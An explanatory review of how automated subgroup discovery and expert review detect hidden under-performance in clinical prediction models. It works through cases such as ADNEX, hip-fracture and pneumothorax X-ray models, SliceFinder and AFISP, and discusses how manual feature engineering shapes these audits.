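# Automated detection of under-performance in clinical machine-learning models and the role of manual feature engineering

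## How a good average can hide failing groups of patients

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's risk from data such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results, past diagnoses or an image. The estimate is usually a probability, either that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or that some event will happen later (a prognostic model). Well-known examples are the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for fractures. Many newer models come from machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases how patient data relate to outcomes. These models are now common in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,203 US hospitals and found that 70% used AI in 2025 to predict risks or health trajectories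 for inpatients.

Developers test a model on evaluation data, which are cases with known outcomes that the model was not trained on. They usually report a few averages over all the patients. A model can do well on those averages and still fail a subgroup, a set of patients who share some characteristic. Subgroup discovery is an automated search for subgroups on which a model performs worse, without a predefined list. How much human labour this search saves depends largely on manual feature engineering, the work of choosing, coding and constructing variables from raw records.

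### Measuring a model's performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as a case study. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The evaluation data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%, with women at or above it considered candidates for more extensive surgery. This threshold reflects a medical judgement that up to nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for each one on a malignant tumour. The counts at the 10% threshold were as follows:

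| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (estimate of 10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk (estimate below 10%) | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model classifies as high risk, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it classifies as low risk, here 296 of 460, or 64%. The remaining 36% is the false-positive rate. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 710 of 894, or 79%.

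Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the outcome is rare. In the intensive-care test data used in *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026), 494 of 4,400 stays ended in death. A model that always predicted survival would be right for 89% of the stays but would identify none of the deaths.

Two further measures use the estimated probabilities directly, without a threshold. One is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the women, so dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave it at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

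Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in every 100 should have the outcome. ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risks. Van Calster and colleagues counted 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the model's predicted probabilities.

### How a subgroup disappears into the average

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, one in ten of whom has the outcome. For 9,500 of them, the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The other 500 share a characteristic that nobody has thought to check. For them, specificity is still 90%, but sensitivity is only 20%.

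| | Patients | With the outcome | Identified by the model | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 950 | 760 | 80% | 89.0% |
| The subgroup | 500 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 83.0% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 1,000 | 770 | 77% | 88.7% |

If the model had performed as well on the subgroup as on everyone else, its overall accuracy would have been 89.0%. The failure lowers that figure by 0.3 percentage points, which few people would notice. The loss in overall accuracy equals the subgroup's share of patients (5%) times its performance gap (6 points). The performance gap is the difference between the subgroup's performance and that of a stated comparison, here everyone else. The gap in accuracy is small because most patients in the subgroup do not have the outcome, and the model still classifies most of those patients correctly. Even if every prediction in the subgroup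 were wrong, overall accuracy would be about 85%.

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares two versions of a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission to hospital, one with race as an input and one without. Both had an overall accuracy of 0.7675 and an AUROC of 0.84. But with race included, sensitivity fell from 0.535 to 0.432 for Black patients and from 0.489 to 0.389 for Hispanic patients. Accuracy among Black patients rose slightly because specificity increased, so an auditor who checked only accuracy in that group would have missed the drop in sensitivity.

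### Why checking age, sex and race is not enough

The usual safeguard is to measure performance separately for each demographic group. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask for results in key subgroups, such as sociodemographic ones, in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction-model studies. Hospitals often do less. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 56.9% evaluated all or most of them for bias.

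Checking a model's performance across demographic groups can miss failures in patients with particular diagnoses. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, built using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model performed consistently across men and women, but its AUROC varied by diagnosis, from 0.87 for infectious diseases and 0.86 for circulatory diseases to 0.77 for neoplasms (cancers and other tumours) and 0.75 for a group made up mainly of patients in palliative care. Some of this variation may not be due to a flaw in the model, since patients who are all close to death are hard to rank against one another.

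*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Each forecast was an interval designed to contain the patient's true value a stated share of the time. The intervals contained it that often for common demographic groups such as men, but less often for groups at high clinical risk. Sometimes the characteristic that matters is missing from the record, which researchers call hidden stratification. For example, a chest X-ray model may miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain when the records don't show who has a drain.

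A model can also look even-handed on race and on gender separately while treating combinations of the two very differently. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example in which half of a population is Black and half white and, independently, half are men and half women. A classifier selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It selects half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks even-handed on both, even though it selects no Black women and all Black men.

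Al Noman and colleagues examined a model that predicts death in intensive care across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. Sensitivity was 0.805 for Black patients as a whole, but it was 0.944 for Black women insured by Medicare and 0.400 for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 0.400 figure is based on only five deaths, of which the model identified two, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. The evidence is firmer for patients whose records list their ethnicity as "other". Their false-positive rate was 0.282 overall and ranged from 0.211 to 0.371 across four combinations of 117 to 207 patients each.

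*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (2026) also reports larger disparities between combined groups than between single-attribute groups, on every measure used. Such results are partly arithmetic, because a group's sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities of its parts, so a finer split always shows a spread at least as wide as the coarser one. We can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether the extra spread reflects a real failure or too little data.

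An auditor would struggle to check every subgroup by hand. A record with 20 yes/no variables has 9,920 subgroups that can be described with at most three conditions, such as "female, diabetic, admitted at night" (40 with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three). At one minute each, a person would need 165 hours to check them. Without the three-condition limit, there are about 3.5 billion subgroups (3 to the power 20, minus 1), because each variable can be required, excluded or ignored. Hospital records hold far more than 20 variables, and in one audit pairs alone produced more than 34,000 candidate subgroups.

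Failing subgroups can be hard to find even with a computer. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a classifier for unfairness across a rich family of subgroups is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem for which theorists expect no fast general solution. This holds even when each subgroup is defined only by joining conditions with "and". Practical search programs therefore often take shortcuts, which can cause them to miss failing subgroups. Subgroups can also have too few patients to evaluate reliably. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to evaluate a model on at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome, or without it if that group is smaller. The median combination in the intensive-care study had about 45 patients and five deaths.

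### The discovery problem, stated formally

The task can now take an exact form. An auditor starts with a model *f* and with evaluation data that give, for each patient, the model's inputs *X*, the true outcome *Y*, and a set of audit variables *W*. An audit variable is a recorded characteristic that serves to define or describe subgroups. The auditor also picks a loss ℓ, which is a penalty for each prediction, a margin ε, and a family *G* of subgroups that someone could describe in terms of *W*. The problem is to find the subgroups *g* in *G* for which

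E[ ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*) | *W* in *g* ] > E[ ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*) ] + ε.

In words: the average penalty among patients in the subgroup exceeds the average penalty among all patients by more than the margin.

A common penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient dies and the model had predicted a 90% risk of death, the loss is 0.11. If it had predicted 10%, the loss is 2.30. A model that predicts a 50% risk for everyone has a loss of 0.69.

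Subgroups must be describable for the search to be useful. Without this restriction, the search could simply return all the patients whom the model got wrong. That set has the worst loss of any set its size, but knowing this helps nobody. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) allows only "and" combinations of variable values and prefers those with fewer conditions. For images, which have no such values, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires a subgroup to be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept that an expert in the field would recognise.

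Chung and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a subgroup with everyone outside it, whereas the formula above compares it with all patients, including the subgroup itself. If the subgroup contains a share *p* of the patients, its gap against all patients is (1 − *p*) times its gap against everyone else. The two gaps are nearly the same for a subgroup of 5%, but the gap against all patients is only half as large when the subgroup contains half the patients. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) fix a size, say 10% of the patients, find the subset of that size with the highest expected loss given *W*, and only then look for rules that describe who is in it.

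Some measures do not fit the formula directly. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so a program cannot average it over individual patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues search for subgroups using a loss, then calculate the AUROC within each candidate subgroup. For calibration, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) replaces the loss with the average of the observed outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk. A subgroup's average is positive when the model underestimates its members' risk and negative when the model overestimates it.

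The search needs a margin because, with a margin of zero, it will nearly always return something on a finite set of patients. To have no gap anywhere, a model would have to predict the right rate for every combination of patient characteristics, a standard that Van Calster and colleagues regard as unattainable in practice.

### Two senses of manual feature engineering

The inputs *X* and the audit variables *W* are separate, and people may build either by hand. "Manual feature engineering" can mean building either one, so claims about removing it are easy to misread.

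Subasri and colleagues gave the Toronto mortality model 91 variables drawn from laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. They averaged the values over 24-hour steps and filled in missing ones by carrying the last known value forward, then the next known value backward. When they also tried adding diagnosis codes, sorted into 22 groups, overall performance improved but the gaps between diagnostic groups widened, so the choice of inputs changed what an audit would find.

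Building audit variables is a different exercise. To audit a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, Subbaswamy and colleagues chose 91 characteristics, including age, sex, hospital size, season of admission, and more than 80 coexisting illnesses. Neher and Wolfson point out that the audit variables can be a subset of the model's inputs, a superset, or an entirely different set. Their example is a stroke score that uses age, sex and previous stroke. An auditor may want to check it across levels of income or education, which the score doesn't use.

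Even when a model needs no hand-built inputs, auditing it can require hand-built variables. Developers don't have to define inputs for a neural network that reads an X-ray directly from its pixels. But an auditor who wants to know whether the network performs poorly for older patients, or for patients X-rayed on a portable machine, still needs a record of each patient's age and the machine used.

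### Where human work enters an audit

Human work can enter an audit at five points, and a method that automates one of them may leave the others untouched.

1. Choosing the variables. Someone decides which characteristics the search may use. The search cannot describe a subgroup by a characteristic left off the list, and will find that subgroup only if it happens to overlap with one that the list can describe.

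2. Coding the raw records. Hospital data arrive as codes, timestamps, free text and measurements. People decide which codes count as lung disease, where to cut age into bands, and what a missing test means. Chung and colleagues group numeric values into ranges because a single value, such as an age of exactly 30, tends to match too few patients to matter.

3. Setting thresholds. The margin, the smallest subgroup worth reporting, the number of conditions in a description and the level of statistical significance all need values. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the production of their list of subgroups as automatic apart from the choice of the 91 variables. But their procedure also relied on a minimum acceptable AUROC, a cut-off for the size of the effect and a limit of three variables per description, and different settings could have given a different list.

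4. Naming a group that was found. A search over recorded variables returns a description along with the group, for instance "anemia and nonspecific lung disease". A program that sorts images by their learned representation, the list of numbers into which a neural network turns each image, needs no audit variables to form its groups, but it may return only a pile of images. Someone then has to work out what they have in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that people can find this hard even when the images do share a clear concept.

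5. Judging whether the group matters. For Neher and Wolfson, whether a gap makes a model unfair depends on its intended use, the patients affected, the size of the difference, and wider ethical and clinical considerations. Poor ranking of mortality risk among palliative patients may change no decision if the hospital uses the model to pick candidates for intensive care and those patients have already declined it. The same gap would matter a great deal if staff used the score to decide when to call a family in.

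## Expert labelling and review of errors

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first studies to look for hidden stratification in medical images. It compared three ways of finding unlabelled subgroups, and a radiologist did almost all of the labelling and review of errors. A shorter preprint by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had already given the main medical results.

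Coarse labels can hide a model's errors on a subgroup. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, at the centre of the lung or at its edge, and a test that uses only the broad label will not show that a model misses one kind. Experts can help find such errors in three ways. In schema completion, they decide in advance which finer subgroups matter and label the evaluation data accordingly. In error auditing, they read the cases that the model got wrong and look for something the cases have in common. In algorithmic measurement, a program sorts the images into groups and compares their error rates, and an expert then examines the groups with high error rates.

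### Labelling subgroups in advance

The first test of schema completion used everyday photographs, for which finer labels already existed. CIFAR-100 holds 60,000 images in 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower classes of equal size. A network trained only on the broad classes performed very unevenly on the narrow ones, with the worst more than 30 percentage points below its broad class. Because any finer split shows some spread, the narrow labels were also shuffled at random within each broad class. The variance between the pieces fell by 66% on average, which means most of the original spread reflected real differences between kinds of image.

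They then deliberately damaged the training data. Removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures cut accuracy on dolphins from 0.78 to 0.64, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. Mislabelling a quarter of the mountain pictures cut accuracy on mountains from 0.90 to 0.73, and accuracy on their broad class from 0.87 to 0.82. Too few examples or wrong labels can therefore each make a model fail on a subgroup with little effect on its average accuracy.

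The first medical test used a model that detects hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994 on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and by how far the bone had shifted.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Subtle (little or no shift) | 38 | 0.900 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
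| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |

The model missed about 12 fractures. At these rates, about seven were cervical and about four were subtle, and some may have been both. Sensitivity was significantly lower for subtle and cervical fractures, but the AUROCs did not differ significantly, so an auditor who compared only AUROCs would have missed the under-performance.

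The second test used MURA, a public collection of about 40,000 X-rays of the arm and shoulder that radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work. A radiologist relabelled 714 cases by type of abnormality. A model trained on the original labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for implanted metal and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (wear of the joints). Metal, which is very easy to see on an X-ray, was the rarest of the three types labelled, so rarity alone does not determine which subgroups a model performs poorly on.

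Part of the gap for joint disease probably comes from the labels. The original radiologists had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of degenerative cases. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022), a thesis that collects this study and its sequels, reports that the team behind MURA suspected many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean "normal for age". A model that learned this convention would score poorly in an audit that counted every worn joint as abnormal, but it would do little harm, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

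### Reading the model's mistakes

The study's best-known result came from error auditing. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A radiologist reviewed the false alarms and missed cases of an existing model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was present for every pneumothorax in the test set. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

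An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated and is at little further risk. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains, so the overall figure mostly described patients who no longer needed the model. The model had probably learned to recognise drains, which are easy to see and common among the positive training cases.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the collection's labels came from a program that searched radiology reports for keywords. In a separate review of 50 images labelled pneumothorax, Oakden-Rayner judged 90% of the labels correct overall but only 60% of those on images without a drain. The 60% figure probably rests on about ten images. If it held throughout the test set, and the original labels served as the answer key, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.80 on the cases without drains, because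 it would rank the 60% that are true cases above every negative and the other 40% no better than chance (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). Wrong labels could then account for much of the difference between 0.94 and 0.77. The paper reporting the gap also raises the possibility that untreated pneumothoraces are often small and hard for anyone to see.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) addressed both doubts in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, testing several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down at a Munich hospital. People had checked each image for a pneumothorax, its size and any tube. One algorithm trained on the ChestX-ray14 images reached an AUROC of 0.767 for one-sided pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without. Size does not explain the difference, since 40% of the cases with a tube and 41% of those without measured under 1 cm. The algorithm could not distinguish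 patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients with a tube but no pneumothorax, as one would expect if it was responding largely to the tube.

Rueckel and colleagues also narrowed the gap. They trained their final algorithm using about 4,000 X-rays on which people had outlined the pneumothorax itself, and it scored 0.892 on images with a tube and 0.831 on those without. The training images also came from more hospitals, including a small share from the one that supplied the test images, so the outlines may not fully explain the narrower gap.

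Another remedy is to put the finer labels into the training data. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) examined a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. Three thoracic radiologists labelled each of the 2,557 test studies. For ordinary pneumothorax the AUROC was 0.981, and the study ruled out a drop of more than 0.05 in each of four groups: patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. The largest drop was in patients who were not upright, and posture was the only one of these characteristics that the 124 findings did not cover. These results are encouraging, but several authors work for the company that sells the model, the test images came from the same sources as the training images, and only 65 of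 the ordinary pneumothoraces had no drain.

Error auditing can also reveal a subgroup missing from an expert's list. Oakden-Rayner and other colleagues later audited the hip-fracture model on 400 X-rays, half showing a fracture. They found nothing alarming in the subgroups they had listed beforehand by age, sex and fracture type, although the subtle-fracture subgroup had only nine cases. A radiologist then reviewed the model's ten errors and noticed that several patients had abnormal bones, from Paget's disease (a disorder that distorts bone) or a badly deformed hip joint. A search of all 400 images found six such cases. The model was wrong on three of them, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

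With only six cases, the 95% interval around that 50% runs from about 12% to 88%. If someone had named the group beforehand, three or more errors among six cases would arise by chance less than once in 4,000 tries. But the radiologist chose the group after seeing the errors, and any set of ten errors will have something in common if one looks hard enough. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, therefore treat such a finding as a hypothesis to test in a larger sample. In their procedure, the auditor reads every available error, compares the errors with cases the model got right, and then labels the suspected characteristic across the whole dataset. The last step is essential because errors alone don't give an error rate. If 30% of the missed fractures are in patients with abnormal bones, the auditor still needs to know how many such patients the model handled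 correctly.

### What experts miss, and what their time costs

Schema completion finds only the characteristics that someone thought to include in the schema, and the list can go out of date as new treatments leave new marks on images and new diseases appear. An error auditor can work without a list but has to recognise the pattern in the errors. A radiologist who sees a series of missed pneumothoraces will notice that the patients have no chest drains, whereas an engineer might not. Neither method finds a characteristic that is not visible on the X-ray, unless the auditor also has the patient's record.

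Rare subgroups are hard to detect with either method. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a condition on which the model fails half the time. About two thirds of test sets of 400 patients would contain nobody with that condition, and the rest would usually contain one person, whose X-ray the model might well classify correctly. A larger test set helps, but it also leaves the auditor with more errors to review. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were especially worried about such subgroups because serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones.

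Expert labelling takes considerable work even at a modest scale. Specialists made more than 7,600 separate readings of the 2,557 studies in the commercial model's test. Oakden-Rayner, working alone, relabelled about 700 images from each of the public collections, which is less than 1% of ChestX-ray14. Labels from a single reader also don't show how often a second radiologist would have assigned a case to a different subgroup.

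### Clustering on the model's own features

Algorithmic measurement was an attempt to save some of this time. The authors used k-means, a standard method that divides items into a chosen number of clusters, *k*. They applied it to the audited model's own learned representation of each image, as follows:

1. Take all the test images in one class, such as pneumothorax, and record the numbers that the model computes for each image just before its final output.
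2. Run k-means with *k* set to 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each run starts with *k* centres, assigns every image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the clusters settle.
3. In each run, ignore clusters of 100 images or fewer. From the rest, keep the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Among the pairs kept, return the one whose centres lie furthest apart.

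An expert would then compare the high-error cluster with the low-error one. To test whether this could work, the authors counted how often subgroups they already knew about appeared in each cluster.

| Known subgroup | Share of its class | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drains, among pneumothoraces | 80% | 17% | 84% |
| Bears, among carnivores | 20% | 36% | 6% |
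| Forests, among outdoor scenes | 20% | 36% | 8% |
| Lamps, among household objects | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Implanted metal, among abnormal MURA cases | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| Joint disease, among abnormal MURA cases | 43% | 12% | 8% |

The procedure worked well for drains. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, and a radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably notice the difference. The procedure also separated bears and forests fairly clearly.

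The clustering method failed on MURA. Metal was about equally common in the two clusters it returned, although the model performed far better on metal than on other abnormalities. The model did worst on joint disease, which made up 43% of the class but only 12% and 8% of these clusters, so most joint disease cases must have been in clusters that the expert would never have seen.

This kind of clustering can only separate images that the model already represents differently. The pneumothorax model seems to have relied on drains, so it probably represented images with and without them very differently. A model that has barely learned to tell a worn joint from a healthy one may have no such difference for k-means to find. The procedure also excludes clusters of fewer than 100 images, so the 38 subtle hip fractures, for instance, could never have formed an eligible cluster of their own. It makes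 the final choice between pairs by distance rather than by the gap in error rates, so it can pass over the pair with the largest gap.

The test was also easier than a real audit, because the authors already knew which subgroups to count. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the procedure a first attempt and left open whether such clusters would be useful in practice. Researchers have since studied that question with more elaborate clustering methods. In the thesis, submitted in November 2021, Oakden-Rayner still considered exhaustive labelling, subgroup testing and audits by people the only reliable methods available.

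## Case studies on hospital records with variables chosen by people

Subgroups found in hospital records come with a description, unlike clusters of X-rays, because the search combines named variables such as diagnoses, age and route of admission. How useful the description is depends on which variables people choose and how they code them.

### SliceFinder: testing short combinations of values

Chung and colleagues built SliceFinder, which treats each combination of variable values as a candidate subgroup. It compares the model's average loss on the subgroup with its average loss on everyone else. In a large dataset even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so SliceFinder also requires a minimum effect size, which measures the gap relative to how much losses vary from case to case:

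effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1 means that the two averages differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Chung and colleagues tested SliceFinder on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's average log loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women. The effect size was only 0.28, because losses varied widely within each sex, so a search with a cut-off of 0.4 would not identify men as a failing subgroup. The search identified married people, who made up almost half of the data and had an effect size of 0.58.

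The main version of the search works as follows:

1. Sort numeric values into ranges, and put the rarest categories of each variable into an "other" group.
2. Calculate the effect size for every subgroup with one condition, and set aside those below the cut-off.
3. Test the rest for statistical significance, starting with the largest. A correction for many tests limits false alarms.
4. Report the subgroups that pass. Add one more condition to each of the others and repeat, until the search has found as many subgroups as the user asked for.

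SliceFinder never adds conditions to a subgroup that it has already reported. This keeps the list short, but if the search reports patients with sepsis, it will not check whether the failure is concentrated in those who also have anemia. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule might hide the subgroups with the largest errors.

### AFISP: finding the worst-performing patients first

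Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities (AFISP) to hospital records. AFISP first finds the patients on whom a model is likely to do worst, then looks for rules that describe them.

The user first chooses the audit variables, *W*. A second model then learns to predict the audited model's loss from *W* alone. Its prediction, the expected loss, is the same for any two patients with the same values of *W*, even if the audited model was right about one and wrong about the other. The program divides the patients into parts and predicts the losses in each part with a model trained on the other parts, so a patient's own outcome does not affect that patient's expected loss.

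Next, AFISP ranks the patients by expected loss and takes the worst of them, up to a chosen share α of the total. Suppose that *W* divides the patients into five cells:

| Cell | Share of patients | Expected loss | Running share, worst first | Average loss in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5% | 0.60 | 5% | 0.60 |
| D | 10% | 0.30 | 15% | 0.40 |
| C | 15% | 0.15 | 30% | 0.275 |
| B | 20% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.205 |
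| A | 50% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.1275 |

The overall loss is 0.1275. If α is 15%, the worst subset is cells D and E, and its average loss is (10 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.60) / 15 = 0.40, about three times the overall loss. If α is 10%, the worst subset is all of E and half of D, and its average loss is 0.45.

The last two columns give the points on the stability curve, which plots the model's performance on the worst subset against the subset's size. The user sets a minimum acceptable performance and picks the largest subset on which the model performs below it.

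Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, had already tested this part of the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They asked how the model's accuracy would change if doctors ordered a laboratory test for different patients while the mix of patients stayed the same. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of emergency patients at one hospital and 23% at another. Among the 39% of patients at the first hospital for whom the model performed worst, the order rate was also 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The estimate therefore predicted a drop in accuracy at a new site, although the test compared only two hospitals, both in the same network.

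The worst subset is usually a mixture of different kinds of patients, so AFISP then uses SIRUS (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) to generate rules that describe who is in it. SIRUS is designed to produce short lists of rules that change little when the data change slightly. It grows thousands of decision trees, each on a random sample of the data. A decision tree repeatedly splits patients with questions such as "is there a diagnosis of sepsis?", and each path through the tree gives a rule. SIRUS keeps the rules that recur in more than a set share of the trees and drops redundant ones.

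SIRUS returned seven rules from the records of 887 *Titanic* passengers. The first gave a survival rate of 19% for men and 74% for women. When Bénard and colleagues repeated the analysis on slightly different parts of the data, two runs shared five or six rules on average. In AFISP, the rules predict whether a record belongs to the subset on which the model performs worst, instead of predicting survival.

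Such rules describe the worst subset only roughly. In the hospital audit, a setting that captured 80% of the worst subset excluded 86% of the other patients. But the worst subset held only a tenth of all patients, so about 60% of the patients selected were not in it.

Finally, AFISP tests each rule's subgroup and keeps it if its AUROC is significantly below the minimum and its effect size is at least 0.4. The effect-size cut-off is much easier to meet than the same cut-off in SliceFinder, because AFISP calculates effect size from expected losses, which vary far less than actual ones. If the losses in the table above were error rates, cell D would have an effect size of 0.49 on actual errors and about 2.2 on expected errors, using SliceFinder's formula for both.

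### The audit of a deterioration model

Subbaswamy and colleagues audited their own imitation of the Advance Alert Monitor, a model that warns of deterioration in patients outside intensive care. The audit's findings do not apply to the original, which reduced deaths when 19 hospitals used it. The imitation used the first data recorded in each hospital stay to predict death in hospital, an unexpected transfer involving intensive care, or a long stay in intensive care. They trained it on records from one hospital in the Johns Hopkins network, evaluated it on 60,998 stays at that hospital and four others, and chose 91 variables for the audit.

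The model's AUROC was 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5%. To set a minimum, the authors trained a simpler model to stand in for an existing system. It scored 0.944, and the new model fell below that on the worst 10% of patients. SIRUS and the filters then produced 13 subgroups:

| No. | Description | AUROC (95% interval) | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 562 |
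| 2 | Nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) | 310 |
| 3 | Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 306 |
| 4 | Sepsis and anemia | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) | 606 |
| 5 | Acute respiratory failure, no bronchitis | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,095 |
| 6 | Nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,468 |
| 7 | Acute respiratory failure | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,137 |
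| 8 | Sepsis | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 1,361 |
| 9 | Hypoxemia | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 1,587 |
| 10 | Nonspecific lung disease, not admitted from the emergency department | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 468 |
| 11 | Nonspecific lung disease, no infection | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) | 422 |
| 12 | Transferred from a nursing facility, admitted from the emergency department | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 2,196 |
| 13 | Transferred from a nursing facility | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 3,035 |

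Four of these subgroups are defined by a single condition, so an auditor who checked one variable at a time would have found them too. The combinations show where the problem is worst. The AUROC was 0.91 for all patients with sepsis, but 0.85 for those who also had anemia and 0.83 for those who also had acute respiratory failure. Other entries nearly duplicate each other. For example, subgroups 5 and 7 differ only by the 42 patients with both respiratory failure and bronchitis.

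The table also mislabels at least one subgroup, because subgroups 2 and 6 have the same description but different counts (310 and 1,468). Subgroup 6 can't be the patients with hypoxemia but without nonspecific lung disease, because there would be 1,277 of them (1,587 − 310). It may be everyone with nonspecific lung disease, a subgroup otherwise missing from the list. This can't be confirmed from the published figures, so a hospital could not tell its staff which patients are in subgroup 6.

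A smaller discrepancy concerns the size of the evaluation data. Subbaswamy and colleagues say the largest subgroup is 4.4% of the total, but 3,035 is 5.0% of 60,998. Elsewhere they say the evaluation data includes about 68,000 people, which would fit the 4.4% better.

As with the palliative patients in Toronto, a low AUROC in these subgroups may mean only that their patients are hard to rank. Most hospital patients are at little risk and easy to tell apart from the very sick, which raises the overall AUROC. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes the same effect in reverse, where a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery had a higher AUROC for Black patients than for white patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, and the same happened with a second model.

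The search for a high expected loss also tends to select patients whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose 1% of one group and 30% of another will deteriorate, and a model with no other information predicts 1% for everyone in the first group and 30% for everyone in the second. Its average log loss is 0.06 in the first group and 0.61 in the second. Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated, but a search based on log loss would pick out the second group.

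Comparing two models on the same patients would help show whether poor results come from the model or from hard cases. The 0.944 threshold is the simpler model's AUROC on all patients, but that model may do even worse than the new one on patients with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the earlier sepsis study. They found the subsets where their model performed worst and scored the same patients with qSOFA, a simple established warning score. Their model was more accurate than qSOFA at every subset size.

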